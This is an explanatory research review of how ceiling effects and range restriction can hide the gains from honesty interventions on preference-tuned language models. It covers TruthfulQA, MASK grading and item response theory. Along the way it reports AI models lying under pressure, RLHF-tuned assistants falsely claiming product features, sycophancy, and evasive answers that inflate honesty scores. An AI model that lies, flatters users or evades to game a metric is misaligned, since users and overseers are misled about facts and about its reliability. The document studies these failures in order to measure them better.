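# Ceiling effects and range restriction in tests of honesty interventions on preference-tuned language models

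## What a null result on a preference-tuned model can mean

Large language models sometimes state falsehoods, including some that contradict what the same model answers when nothing pushes it to lie. Honesty interventions are changes to a model's prompt, training or internal computation that aim to make it more honest or more truthful. Some of these methods raised scores by a wide margin on early models, but similar methods have sometimes done little on later models, which developers had trained heavily on human judgements of good answers. A null result, meaning no clear difference between a model with the intervention and the same model without it, is ambiguous here. The method may have failed, the later model may have started with such a high score that the test had no room to show an improvement, or something else may explain the result.

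### Honesty and truthfulness

Truthfulness is how closely a model's statements match the facts, and honesty is how closely they match what the model believes. In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) measure a model's belief as the answer it gives consistently to neutral questions.

One of their facts, that the US poverty rate in 2020 was 11.4%, illustrates the difference between truthfulness and honesty. Suppose a model puts the rate under 5% when asked a neutral question, then writes the same thing in a press release. The release is untruthful but honest, since the model has repeated its own mistake. If another model answers the neutral question with 11.4% but writes "under 5%" in the release because the client wants good news, it is lying.

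Real models show the same split between accuracy and honesty. In *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 86.46% for accuracy but only 68.99% for honesty on MASK, which compares a model's statements under pressure with its neutral answers.

### What preference tuning does to a model

After its first round of training, a language model continues text. Developers usually then train it on example answers, and after that on judgements about which of two answers is better. This last step is called preference tuning. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers fit a separate reward model to the judgements and adjust the language model to earn a higher reward, with a penalty for moving far from its starting point. Direct preference optimization (DPO) has the same goal but fits the language model directly to the judgements. Preference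 tuning narrows the range of answers a model gives. *What Is Lost in Post-Training* (Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer, 2026) explains that these methods move probability toward better-rewarded answers, and that strong optimization pressure makes the model almost certain to choose the better-rewarded answer even when the difference in reward is small.

Whether a preference-tuned model's narrower range of answers is also more honest depends on what the training rewarded. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, studied a shopping assistant before and after RLHF aimed at the customer's immediate satisfaction. When the assistant had no information about whether a product had a feature the customer wanted, it claimed that it did in 20.9% of cases before RLHF and 84.5% after. When its information showed that the product lacked the feature, false claims rose from 11.8% to 67.9%. The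 researchers interpret this less as confusion about the truth than as a lack of commitment to reporting it.

That reward was deliberately narrow, whereas commercial preference tuning mixes many aims. The wider evidence is also less clean. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) accepts, in its review of earlier work, that some kinds of sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) can strengthen after RLHF, but calls the evidence mostly observational. Still, the evidence is enough that researchers should not assume a preference-tuned model has a high honesty baseline, though it may have one, without measuring it.

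### The main kinds of intervention

The simplest intervention is an honesty prompt. Ren and colleagues added an instruction to be honest and truthful, and the honesty score rose by 12.2% for Llama-2-7B and 8.8% for Llama-2-13B. A few-shot prompt places sample answers ahead of the question. Fine-tuning changes the model's weights. Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026), in *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, for instance, trained models on honest replies given after instructions to deceive. A steering vector changes the model's activations (the internal numbers that pass from layer to layer) but not its weights. To build a simple one, researchers record the activations on honest and on dishonest text and subtract the dishonest average from the honest one. They then add the difference to the activations while the model writes its answer.

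The best-known early success is a steering method, described in *Inference-Time Intervention* by Li, Patel and colleagues (2023). They used TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite popular misconceptions. They fed true and false answers to the model LLaMA-7B and recorded the output of each attention head, one of the many small units in a layer that carry information between words. For each head, they trained a probe, a simple classifier, to distinguish true answers from false ones using only that head's output. Many probes did no better than chance, but the best reached 83.3% accuracy on answers not used in training. They selected the 48 heads with the most accurate probes and computed, for each one, the direction from its average output on false answers to its average output on true answers. At every step as the model generated text, they shifted each selected head's output along its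 direction by a fixed multiple of that head's normal spread.

On Alpaca, a version of LLaMA-7B fine-tuned to follow instructions, the score for answers both true and informative rose from 32.5% to 65.1%. On Vicuna, also fine-tuned from LLaMA-7B, it rose from 51.5% to 74.0%. The drawback of a stronger intervention was that the model answered "I have no comment" more often.

These results are dated, since far stronger models have replaced all three. The conditions also made large gains easier to show, because Alpaca and Vicuna were trained on example answers rather than preference judgements, and Alpaca's baseline of 32.5% left about two thirds of the scale for improvement. A method that doubles a score of 32.5% cannot double a score of 90%, however well it works, because the scale ends at 100%.

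### Six explanations of a null result

When an honesty intervention doesn't change a recent preference-tuned model's score, there are at least six possible explanations. More than one can be true at once, and each leads to a prediction that researchers can test.

The test may be unable to record a gain because the model already scores close to the test's effective ceiling. This ceiling is the highest score a perfectly honest model would get, given the test's wrong answer keys, ambiguous questions and grading errors. The distance from a model's baseline score to the ceiling is its headroom. The natural check is to read the remaining failures, since most of them will be faults in the test if this explanation is right. A positive control also helps. If a change already known to improve honesty also fails to move the score, the test becomes a more likely cause of the null result than the method.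 Preference tuning alone does not put a model near the ceiling. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), three steering methods raised Llama-3.3-70B's score on MASK from 53.6% to between 75.5% and 81.2%. In *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025), spreading the steering across layers improved honesty on the same benchmark in six of seven instruction-tuned models.

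Alternatively, the model is already honest in the situations tested. The test then works, but the intervention has nothing to fix in those situations, although the model may still lie elsewhere. Evidence for this would be transcripts without lies on the original test, together with lies on other topics or under heavier pressure that the same intervention does reduce. Casademunt and colleagues looked for situations in which models do lie. Chinese developers train the Qwen3 models to censor political subjects, and the models often state falsehoods about the Tiananmen protests or Falun Gong but occasionally answer correctly. The researchers generated 960 questions on 12 sensitive topics, kept the 100 on which Qwen3-32B was least accurate, and held back 90 of those for the final test. Almost every method they tried raised honesty on those questions. Across ten responses to each question, the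 smaller of their two models revealed 26% of the relevant facts at baseline and 73% after honesty fine-tuning. They also considered a DeepSeek model distilled into Llama but dropped it because it produced falsehoods much less often, so a null result on it would have meant little.

A null result can also mean that the intervention does not act on the tuned model. This explanation fits when there is plenty of headroom and a comparison method improves the score on the same items, but the intervention does nothing or ruins the model's prose before it changes any answers. *AntiPaSTO* (Clark, 2026) offers the most direct evidence on training stages, using OLMo-3, a model family with a checkpoint released after each stage. Clark trained a steering method on the words "honest" and "dishonest" and scored it on moral dilemmas, with an index that credits answers flipped the intended way and penalises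 unintended flips. In the ordinary chat branch, the index fell from 1.8 after supervised fine-tuning to 0.6 after DPO and 0.3 in the final model. In the branch trained for reasoning, it fell from 4.2 to 1.2 after DPO, then rose to 6.4. The pattern is suggestive, but the effects are tiny. The widest gap between any two of these stages is about as large as the typical spread between random seeds, which Clark gives as 5 to 7 points.

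Other work makes a failure of mechanism plausible but doesn't tie it to preference tuning. In *Steering off Course*, Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025) tested three steering methods on up to 36 models from 14 families and found that the effects varied greatly from model to model. *Steering Might Stop Working Soon*, a 2026 forum post, used a very simple vector to try to make Gemma 3 models say that the caracara, which is a falcon, is an owl. The larger models became incoherent before they gave the wrong answer. However, that experiment compares model sizes, not training stages, and its author suspects that implanting one specific false fact is unusually hard.

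Tuning can also make prompts less effective. Dierking and colleagues trained models toward one side of a cultural disagreement and found that they became progressively worse at adopting the other side on request, mostly because they could no longer identify which answer matched the request. The study did not test honesty, but if the result carries over, an honesty prompt should lose the most effect in models whose tuning rewarded behaviour that conflicts with honesty.

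An intervention can also change a model's answers without working through its intended mechanism. *Models don't seem to be dishonest in the way humans are*, a forum report, examines whether training on labelled answers carries over to unrelated honesty tests. On questions about Chinese censorship, the training changed the model's answers by the same amount whether the labels were true or false. Because the answers changed, a ceiling cannot explain the result. The effect came from something in the training other than the truth of the labels.

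Sometimes an intervention still beats the untouched model but no longer beats a simpler method, such as a good prompt. This is not strictly a null result, but reports of "no gain" do not always distinguish the two. Telling them apart requires three scores: baseline, intervention and comparison method. Mark Kurzeja and a co-author found that steering vectors raised TruthfulQA scores by more than 10% on one version of Google's Gemini 1.5. On the next version, prompting worked much better, the vectors did not beat it, and the project ended. In 2023, Li and colleagues had already reported a test in which prompting did better. With every method limited to 5% of the TruthfulQA questions, LLaMA-7B scored 49.5% with few-shot prompting and 43.5% with inference-time intervention.

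The test may have too few items to detect a gain. A model that passes 80 of 100 items has a margin of error of about 8 points either way, and the difference between two separate runs of that size has a margin of about 11, so a true gain of 5 points would usually go unnoticed. An interval around the estimated gain that includes both zero and a worthwhile improvement is a sign of this problem, and it means the study has not shown that the method fails. Clark's results on values other than honesty include a severe example. Steering toward friendliness scored 12.8 on the index, with a spread of 15.1 across three seeds. Clark attributes the high variance on some values to small pools of dilemmas.

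Finally, the test may measure something other than what the intervention changes. Across 27 models, Ren and colleagues found that factual accuracy rose with the computing power used in training (a rank correlation of 0.87), while honesty under pressure tended to fall (−0.60). Stopping a model from contradicting its own beliefs doesn't teach it new facts, so its score on a knowledge test could stay flat even as it became more honest. That score would probably follow model size and general ability, and miss improvements that comparing the model's statements with its beliefs would detect.

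Scoring the same questions differently can have a similar effect. Inference-time intervention raised Alpaca's score on written answers by 32.6 points, but on the multiple-choice form of TruthfulQA it raised accuracy only from 27.8% to 31.9%. A reader who saw only the multiple-choice figure might think the method nearly useless. A ceiling can hardly explain the small gain, since the model still got roughly 70% of the questions wrong.

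### Ceiling effects and range restriction

A ceiling effect is the loss of information that occurs when scores cluster near the highest value a test can record. If 8 of a test's 100 items have wrong answer keys, a perfectly honest model scores 92. An intervention that removed every lie would then raise the score of a model that starts at 50 by 42 points, but it would raise the score of a model that starts at 90 by only 2. Ordinary noise could easily hide a 2-point gain.

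Range restriction weakens a correlation because the sample covers only a narrow part of a variable's range. Unlike a ceiling effect, it can occur in the middle of the scale. Suppose twenty models have honesty scores between 30 and 90, and a second measure, such as how often users catch each model in a lie, tracks those scores with errors of about 5 points. Across a 60-point range, errors of that size barely obscure the relationship. If only the models scoring between 60 and 64 are included, the errors are larger than the differences between models and the correlation almost disappears, even though no model is near the top of the scale.

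Studies of preference-tuned models can have both a ceiling effect and range restriction, because a sample of similar models that all score around 90 has scores near the top of the scale and close to each other. Fixing a ceiling effect requires harder or cleaner items, and adding more models of the same kind does not help. Range restriction weakens claims about how two measures move together across models, so testing those claims requires a more varied set of models. A simple comparison of one model with and without an intervention does not depend on that variation.

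## Finding the highest score a test can record

A test's effective ceiling is the score a perfectly honest model would get. A researcher who doesn't know this ceiling can't tell whether a baseline of 92% leaves 8 points of room for improvement or 2. Much of the evidence on honesty interventions comes from two tests, TruthfulQA and MASK. TruthfulQA checks a model's answers against a key, while MASK checks a model's statements against the model's own beliefs, so different kinds of error limit the highest score on each test.

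### TruthfulQA

Stephanie Lin, Jacob Hilton and Owain Evans released TruthfulQA in 2021. Its 817 questions cover 38 categories, including health, law and conspiracies. One is about what happens if you crack your knuckles a lot, and a model that has picked up the folk belief from web text will answer arthritis. To make the test hard, the researchers tried candidate questions on GPT-3 and discarded most of those it answered correctly, which left 437. They then used what they had learned to write 380 more without testing them.

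Questions that fool one model do not stay hard for its successors. Ren and colleagues report that larger models at first did worse on TruthfulQA because they repeated misconceptions more often, but that scores then improved as models grew larger still. By 2025 most leading models scored high on truthfulness tests, yet many of them lied when a MASK prompt gave them a reason to. A high truthfulness score is therefore poor evidence that an honesty intervention has nothing left to fix.

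In TruthfulQA's free-answer format, the model writes a sentence or two and a human or a trained judge model decides whether the answer is true. "I have no comment" counts as true, so researchers also grade whether each answer is informative and often report the share that are both true and informative. The original multiple-choice format, MC1, offers one true answer among several false ones and credits the model if it gives the true one the highest probability. MC2 lists several true and several false answers, and the score is the share of probability that falls on the true ones. A model that always leaves 5% of its probability on false answers scores 95% on MC2, though it might get every MC1 item right.

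Human participants in the original study answered 94% of a sample of the questions truthfully. The other 6% presumably reflects both human mistakes and disputable answer keys, so the figure is only a rough guide to the ceiling.

MC1's false options are also often variations on one misconception, so a model may be able to pick the odd one out without knowing the subject, and researchers who worked on steering Gemini came to doubt the test. In January 2025 Evans, Lin and James Chua published a replacement with one true and one false answer per question. Models scored about the same on both versions, which suggests that few were exploiting the shortcut, but the authors recommended switching in case later models did. The new format cannot fix answers that are marked wrongly or have gone out of date, and the questions and answers may already have entered training data during their years online.

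### What wrong keys do to a score

The effect of wrong keys is easiest to work out for two-option items. Suppose a fraction *e* of the keys are wrong and the errors fall on easy and hard items alike. Let *p* be the model's true rate of choosing the correct answer. The model earns credit when both it and the key are right, which happens with probability (1 − *e*)*p*. It also earns credit when both are wrong, with probability *e*(1 − *p*), because there is only one wrong answer to choose. Adding the two gives:

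observed score = *e* + (1 − 2*e*)*p*

If 5% of the keys are wrong, a perfect model scores 95%. A model whose true rate rises from 90% to 95% goes from 86% to 90.5% on the test, so a true gain of 5 points shows as 4.5.

The lost headroom usually matters more than the half point of shrinkage. Solving the formula for *p* gives *p* = (observed score − *e*) / (1 − 2*e*), so an observed 92% corresponds to a true rate of about 96.7%. The test can show only 3 more points of improvement, although the model appears to have 8 left to gain. A score clearly above 95% should worry the researcher, since a model can only score that high by agreeing with wrong keys.

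With four options, a mistaken model gets credit only if it picks the particular wrong answer that the key marks as correct. If its mistakes are spread evenly across the three false options, the ceiling is still 95%, but a 5-point gain in accuracy raises the score by only about 4.7 points.

Errors in a real answer key are rarely spread this evenly. On a test of popular misconceptions, the people who write the key may believe some of them and mark the popular false answer as correct. An intervention that corrected those misconceptions in a model would lower the model's score on those items.

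### Using item response theory to find bad items

Reading every item is the surest way to find wrong answer keys, but it is slow. Item response theory (IRT), a family of models from educational and psychological testing, can reduce the number of items to read. It estimates each test-taker's ability and each item's difficulty together from the pattern of passes and failures. Stronger test-takers should pass an item more often than weaker ones, so if they fail it more often, its answer key may be wrong.

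*Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (Land and Bikel, 2026) applied this idea to the answers of 114 models on 20,986 items from seven benchmarks. Four of the benchmarks test judgements about which response is better, and three test science or mathematics. The paper used a version of IRT that gives each item its own upper limit, the probability that an arbitrarily strong model would match the answer key.

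They first estimated the models' abilities from items whose results agreed with the overall ranking, so that bad items would not distort the scale. They then held the abilities fixed and fitted each item twice, once with an upper limit of 100% and once with 0%. They flagged an item when the 0% version fit the answers better, which happens when stronger models are less likely to match the answer key.

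The method flagged 874 items. Among the 200 most suspicious, 95% had wrong keys. Across all 874, 81% had either a wrong key or no single defensible answer, compared with 3% of the items it did not flag. A much simpler method, ranking items by how many of the ten strongest models disagreed with the key, reached 91.5% on its own top 200. The simpler method may be enough for a team that only needs a list of items to read.

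These percentages rely on GPT-5.4, which combined the judgements of several strong models to decide which keys were wrong. A mistake that strong models share could therefore lead both the method and the check to mark a correct key as wrong. If the percentages are accurate, they imply that 6 or 7% of the roughly 19,000 items in the final analysis were bad, and that the method missed around two fifths of them. The number of flagged items is therefore a poor estimate of *e*, and a researcher should also read some of the items that the method did not flag.

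Bad labels most often came from the way benchmark builders had generated or checked them. In one item about business etiquette in Japan, the answer marked as better stated that women are expected to take the lead in meetings, while the rejected answer gave ordinary advice about hierarchy and formal titles. Other errors came unchanged from older datasets, and some reappeared in many variants. The remaining items had duplicate options, answers that depended on a convention, or two responses of nearly equal quality.

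Skywork-Reward V2 Llama 8B, a model that scores other models' answers, agreed with 78% of the answer keys flagged as wrong, compared with 38% for similar models. Land and Bikel think its training data may have overlapped with the benchmarks, or its developers may have optimised it too closely for them. Either could push a score past the effective ceiling.

The audit covered neither TruthfulQA nor MASK. Extending it to them would require answers from many models of widely varying ability, because an item that every model passes provides no information about its answer key. Land and Bikel dropped 1,685 items on which all the models that write answers agreed. On a test near its ceiling, where researchers most need the method, the share of such items would be much larger, leaving fewer to analyze.

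### How MASK identifies a lie

MASK has 1,500 items, 1,000 of them public. Each starts with a checkable claim, such as that the San Diego Zoo has living woolly mammoths. The model receives a human-written pressure prompt in which honesty conflicts with some other goal. It might have to invent statistics, continue a draft that contains a falsehood, or stand by a false statement it made earlier.

In separate conversations, the researchers ask the model neutral questions about the same proposition. They ask the main question three times. For a yes-or-no proposition, they then ask two related questions to check that the belief is stable. If the answers conflict, they record that the model has no belief. They skip this stage when the pressure prompt supplies the facts. *Replicating the MASK benchmark on the latest frontier models*, a blog post about an independent rerun of the test, reports 274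 public items of this kind.

A judge model then reads each response and extracts the answer it gives to the proposition. The judge is GPT-4o for yes-or-no items and o3-mini for numerical ones, according to Scale Labs' *MASK*, the test's public leaderboard page. Under the strict rule for extracting answers, "all scientific evidence indicates" commits the model to an answer, but "some people say" does not. A program then compares the model's statement with its belief, because Ren and colleagues found that asking a judge directly whether the two matched was unreliable. The response counts as honest if they match, as a lie if they don't, and as neither if the model evaded the issue or had no belief.

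Except where the prompt supplies the facts, the program compares the model's statement with its belief, so an error in the answer key affects the accuracy score but not the honesty score. Badly written scenarios and grading mistakes limit the highest honesty score the test can record. During data collection, independent auditors checked a random tenth of the items, aiming for an error rate below 5%.

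### When the judge is wrong

Ren and colleagues labelled 150 examples by hand to test the grading, and the automated pipeline agreed with the manual labels in 86.4% of cases. That figure does not separate honest responses graded as lies from lies the pipeline missed, so it does not give the ceiling.

Suppose the pipeline marks a fraction *a* of non-lying responses as lies and misses a fraction *b* of real lies. If *h* is the true share of responses that are not lies, the observed score is *b* + (1 − *a* − *b*)*h*. The ceiling is 1 − *a*, and missed lies do not affect it. With *a* at 2% and *b* at 20%, a model that never lies scores 98%. If the two rates are swapped, it scores 80%. In both cases a true gain of 5 points shows as 3.9, so readers cannot infer the ceiling from the shrinkage alone.

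The strict rule about commitment lets a vaguely worded lie pass as evasion, but the pipeline may also count a performance as a lie. xAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* uses a version of the test called MASK-Rectified, which does not count a response as a lie when the model is obviously and knowingly playing a role. Whether this corrects or weakens the test depends on the scenario. A character's line in a play deceives nobody, but a false press release can mislead its readers even if the model wrote it as a publicist. Ren and colleagues tried to exclude clear role-play when they built the dataset, so in their view most of what remained should count.

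The belief questions are another source of error. According to the blog post on rerunning MASK, a widely used implementation at first judged beliefs more strictly than the original method. This would tend to raise the honesty score, since a model without a recorded belief cannot be counted as lying. Changing the judge model can also change the score, so a baseline from one team's pipeline is not a safe comparison for an intervention run on another's.

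### Evasion counts as not lying

MASK's headline score is one minus the lying rate. A model can therefore approach 100% by telling the truth, by refusing to commit itself, or by having no stable beliefs to contradict. The table below uses results from Ren and colleagues (2025) to show how much this matters. Its "neither" category combines evasion with lack of belief.

| Model | Lies | Honest | Neither | Headline score |
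|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 2 | 63.0% | 14.2% | 22.8% | 37.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 53.5% | 20.8% | 25.7% | 46.5% |
| GPT-4o | 44.5% | 21.8% | 33.7% | 55.5% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 28.0% | 21.6% | 50.4% | 72.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 26.6% | 47.6% | 25.8% | 73.4% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 13.1% | 13.9% | 73.0% | 86.9% |

Llama 3.2 1B, a tiny model, beats Claude 3.7 Sonnet by 13.5 points on the headline score but gives an honest answer less than a third as often. The Llama model answered only 23.0% of the belief questions accurately, so it probably had few stable beliefs to contradict. Llama 3.1 405B and Claude 3.7 Sonnet have almost equal headline scores, but Claude stated its belief more than twice as often.

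The metric is reasonable for a test of lying, but it is a weak basis for claims that an intervention made a model more honest. If Grok 2 had declined to comment every time it would otherwise have lied, its score would have risen from 37% to 100% even though it gave no additional honest answers.

*Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* describes Llama-3.3-70B's baseline of 53.6% as the fraction of honest answers. For the same model, Ren and colleagues found that 24.7% of answers were honest and 55.1% were not lies. The 53.6% is therefore almost certainly the fraction of answers that were not lies. Evasive answers count toward that fraction, so some of the reported gains from steering may come from evasion.

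Ren and colleagues also calculated a normalised score, which leaves out items on which the model has no belief. That removes most of the advantage of a small, confused model, but evasive answers still count in the model's favour.

### How much room MASK had left in 2026

The 2025 lying rates are out of date. Even Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the least dishonest of the ten leading models that Ren and colleagues highlighted, lied on more than a quarter of the items. By September 2025 the best score on the 500 private items had reached 96.13%, according to an earlier copy of the leaderboard, Scale AI's *MASK*. The best score in the later copy, from Scale Labs, is 96.28%, plus or minus 0.41 points.

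Even if the ceiling were exactly 100%, the model could gain only 3.7 points, or about 19 items out of 500. An intervention that halved its remaining lies would change nine or ten of them. With a ceiling of 98%, only eight or nine items would be left to fix. Because the model scored so high, false accusations cannot have affected more than 3.7% of its responses, so the ceiling for a model that answers in a similar way is probably not far below 96%. A more forthright model might be falsely accused more often, because it makes more statements that the judge could misread.

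Scores vary widely among other models released or tested in 2026. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a set of notes on a system card from Anthropic, lists 95.4% for Claude Mythos Preview, 90.3% for Opus 4.6 and 89.1% for Sonnet 4.6. In the *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b scored 88.3%, while Code World Model, a programming model from Meta, scored around 45%. An intervention could thus raise Code World Model's score by some 50 points on a test where Mythos Preview has little room to improve. The blog post on rerunning MASK reported a similar split. Two of the newer models it covered were much more honest than their size would predict, while most of the others still fitted the old pattern in which models trained with more computing power lied more.

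xAI's figures show how hard it can be to follow a score over time. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) has Grok 4 lying on 43% of items and Grok 4.20 on 27%, using what the company calls a modified version of MASK. xAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* then gives a rate of 0.67% on MASK-Rectified, and the card for Grok 4.6 gives 1.90%. No longer counting role-play as lying can only lower the rate. Without a score for one of these models under both sets of rules, nobody can tell how much of the fall from 27% to under 1% came from the model and how much from the grading.

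Newer models do not always score closer to the maximum. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) describes Mythos 5.1 as less honest under pressure than recent Claude models. Mythos 5.1 more often followed instructions to assert things it knew to be false when it judged the harm to be low.

Stricter scoring can leave more room for improvement without any new items. Ren and colleagues ran each pressure prompt ten times and counted an item as a lie if the model lied even once. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's lying rate rose from 26.6% to 42.1%, and Llama 3.2 1B's from 13.1% to 35.8%. This method catches rare lies, but it also gives the judge ten chances to mislabel an honest response as a lie. If each response independently had a 1% risk of being mislabeled, a perfectly honest model would fail nearly 10% of the items, and the ceiling would fall to about 90%.

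### Estimating the ceiling for a particular study

Published scores can suggest whether a ceiling is likely, but a small audit of the study's own transcripts is more reliable because the effective ceiling depends on the items, the grader and the kind of answers a model gives.

1. Draw a random sample of failures from the baseline and intervention runs and mix them, so that readers do not know which run each came from. Add a smaller sample of passes, because failures alone cannot reveal the lies and wrong answers that the grader let through. For MASK, readers need the answers to the belief questions as well as the response under pressure.

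2. Have two people relabel each transcript independently as honest, a lie, evasive or without a clear belief, with a separate label for items that have no fair answer. On a test with a key, they should check the key against a current source. Keep the original grades, so that the study can report its results under both.

3. Estimate the ceiling from the test's faults. Suppose a model passes 450 of 500 items and readers find that 20 of the 50 failures were honest answers with a bad grade. The ceiling is then about 96%, with a margin of nearly 2 points either way, and the headroom is about 6 points instead of 10. If the sample of passes also reveals wrong keys that happened to match the model's mistakes, the ceiling is lower still. Lies that the judge missed do not lower it, but they do mean that the model's true baseline is lower than its score.

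4. Report honest answers, evasion, missing beliefs and lies separately, before and after the intervention. If lies fall from 10% to 4% while honest answers stay at 60%, the score has risen by 6 points and the model is no more forthcoming than it was.

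## Putting gains from different baselines on one scale

Suppose an honesty prompt raises an older model's score from 50% to 62.2% and a preference-tuned model's score from 97% to 98.2%. In percentage points, the first gain is about ten times the second. Yet the prompt may have affected both models equally, because the same effect changes a score less when it is already near 100%. To compare the two gains, researchers need a scale with no upper limit, and they need to justify using it.

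### Log-odds and item response models

The log-odds of passing an item is the natural logarithm of the chance of passing divided by the chance of failing. A 50% chance has log-odds of 0, a 90% chance about 2.2, and a 97% chance about 3.5. The scale has no upper limit.

The simplest item response model, named after the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch, has one parameter for each item:

Pr(pass) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θ − *b*)))

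Here θ is the language model's level of honesty and *b* is the item's difficulty. When the two are equal, the model has an even chance of passing. The log-odds of passing are θ − *b*, so an intervention that raises θ by 0.5 adds 0.5 to the log-odds on every item. If all the items are equally difficult, that raises a score of 50% to 62.2%, 90% to 93.7%, or 97% to 98.2%.

Wang, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks*, fitted this model to the behaviour of nine language models, including how well they resist sycophancy over several turns. They ran each item 40 times per language model, which gave a pass rate for every pairing of language model and item.

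A two-parameter model also lets items differ in how sharply they separate strong test-takers from weak ones:

Pr(pass) = 1 / (1 + exp(−*a*(θ − *b*)))

The extra parameter *a* is the item's discrimination. Raising θ by 0.5 now adds 0.5 × *a* to the log-odds. A language model that starts at 90% reaches 96.1% on items with a discrimination of 2 but only 92.0% on those with a discrimination of 0.5. Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025) fitted two-parameter models to the results of 102 language models on six benchmarks, including TruthfulQA, in *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*. Many of the items with low discrimination had wrong labels.

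Both formulas assume that a strong enough model passes every time. Multiplying the right-hand side by an upper limit *u* below 1 removes that assumption:

Pr(pass) = *u* / (1 + exp(−*a*(θ − *b*)))

For a whole test, *u* is the effective ceiling. If the ceiling is 98%, the three shifts of 0.5 move scores from 49.0% to 61.0%, from 88.2% to 91.8%, and from 95.1% to 96.2%. A researcher who assumed a ceiling of 100% would calculate changes in log-odds of 0.49, 0.41 and 0.27, and might conclude that the intervention worked only half as well on the best model. Replacing the usual log-odds of a score *s* with ln(*s* / (*u* − *s*)) corrects this and gives a change of 0.5 in all three cases. On two-option tests, the researcher first needs to convert the observed score to a true rate, using the formula for wrong keys.

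The correction depends on an accurate estimate of the ceiling. Wang, Yu and Zhang cite two models, Claude Opus and Qwen Plus, that scored 91.3% and 90.4% on GPQA, a test of difficult science questions. On a harder version of the test, the gap between them exceeded 20%. The harder version has different questions, so this does not prove that GPQA has a particular ceiling, such as 92%. But the assumed ceiling changes the corrected gap considerably. With a ceiling of 100%, the GPQA scores differ by only 0.11 in log-odds, equivalent to under 3 points in the middle of the scale. With a ceiling of 95% the difference is 0.23, and with a ceiling of 92% it is 0.84, or about 20 points in the middle. When scores are close to the ceiling, an error of a few points in estimating it can therefore greatly change the result.

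Converting two published totals to log-odds can also misstate a gain, because the formulas describe single items and published scores are averages. Suppose a model always passes 80% of the items and has an even chance on the rest, for a total of 90%. A shift of 0.5 in log-odds lifts the uncertain items to 62.2% and the total to 92.4%, but converting the totals gives a shift of only 0.31. If the model had started with a 90% chance of passing each item, the same shift would have raised the total to 93.7%. Fitting an item response model to the individual passes and failures avoids this error.

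No conversion can supply information that the test did not collect. With 500 items in each of two independent runs, the margin of error on a log-odds shift of 0.5 is about 0.25 when the baseline is 50% and about 0.8 when it is 97%. At the 97% baseline, the interval includes zero.

### Three ways to report a gain

The gain in percentage points is the number of additional items the model passes per hundred. The share of remaining errors removed is that gain divided by the headroom. The change in log-odds is the shift in the item response model. The values below are for the running example, with a ceiling of 100%, and were calculated before rounding.

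| Baseline | After | Percentage points | Share of errors removed | Change in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 62.2% | 12.2 | 24.5% | 0.5 |
| 90% | 93.7% | 3.7 | 36.8% | 0.5 |
| 97% | 98.2% | 1.2 | 38.6% | 0.5 |

When pass rates are near 100%, the share of errors removed and the change in log-odds are nearly equivalent measures, because the chance of passing hardly changes and the odds depend mostly on the chance of failing. Halving the errors in this range adds about 0.7 to the log-odds. At lower pass rates, the two measures can disagree about which of two results is better.

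An intervention might raise an older model's score from 50% to 70% and a newer model's from 90% to 95%. The older model gains more in percentage points (20 against 5) and in log-odds (0.85 against 0.75), but its error rate falls by only 40%, while the newer model's falls by half. If the older model had reached only 65%, its log-odds gain would have been 0.62, and it would have gained more than the newer model only in percentage points.

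In published results too, the choice of measure can determine whether steering looks weaker on a better model. On TruthfulQA, inference-time intervention raised Alpaca's score from 32.5% to 65.1% and Vicuna's from 51.5% to 74.0%. Vicuna, which scored higher before the intervention, gained less than Alpaca in percentage points (22.5 versus 32.6) and in log-odds (0.99 versus 1.35), but the share of errors removed was nearly equal, at 46% for Vicuna and 48% for Alpaca.

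### Comparisons that depend on the scale

Statisticians call it an interaction when the effect of one factor depends on another, as when an intervention helps one type of model more than another. Changing the measurement scale can create or remove an interaction. Wagenmakers, Krypotos and colleagues (2011), in *On the interpretation of removable interactions*, illustrate this with a car journey of 100 km. Going from 40 to 50 km/h is the same increase in speed as going from 60 to 70 km/h, but the first saves 30 minutes and the second saves about 14.

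The classic treatment comes from memory research. Loftus (1978), in *On interpretation of interactions*, imagined an experiment in which the chance of a correct answer falls more between 5 and 20 seconds in one condition than in a second. The experimenter records this chance but wants to know about the quality of the information in memory. Loftus drew four rising curves that could link the two and applied each to the same scores. With two of the curves, quality also fell faster in the first condition. With another it fell equally fast in both, and with the last it fell more slowly in the first.

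An S-shaped curve, such as those in item response models, steepens in its lower part and flattens in its upper part, so knowing only that the curve has this shape does not tell a researcher which way a comparison of gains is distorted. Loftus showed that if all the scores are known to lie on the flattening part, the only ambiguous pattern is a smaller gain at a higher baseline, which is also the pattern that usually prompts talk of a ceiling. If an intervention adds 5 points to a model at 70% and 8 points to a model at 90%, flattening cannot explain the difference, and the underlying effect on the model at 90% must be larger. Equal gains in points would also imply a larger effect on the model at 90%.

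Some differences survive every rescaling that keeps scores in the same order. For two models, the test is whether one model's move lies inside the other's, or runs in the opposite direction:

- If the intervention raises an older model from 50% to 62% and lowers a tuned model from 90% to 86%, no rescaling can make the effects equal. A reversal of sign is a real interaction.
- If the older model goes from 50% to 92% and the newer one from 85% to 88%, both improve but they change places. The range from 85 to 88 lies inside the range from 50 to 92, so the older model's gain is larger on any scale.
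- If the older model goes from 50% to 62% and the newer one from 90% to 92%, the ranges do not overlap. Stretching the top of the scale can make the gains equal or reverse their order.

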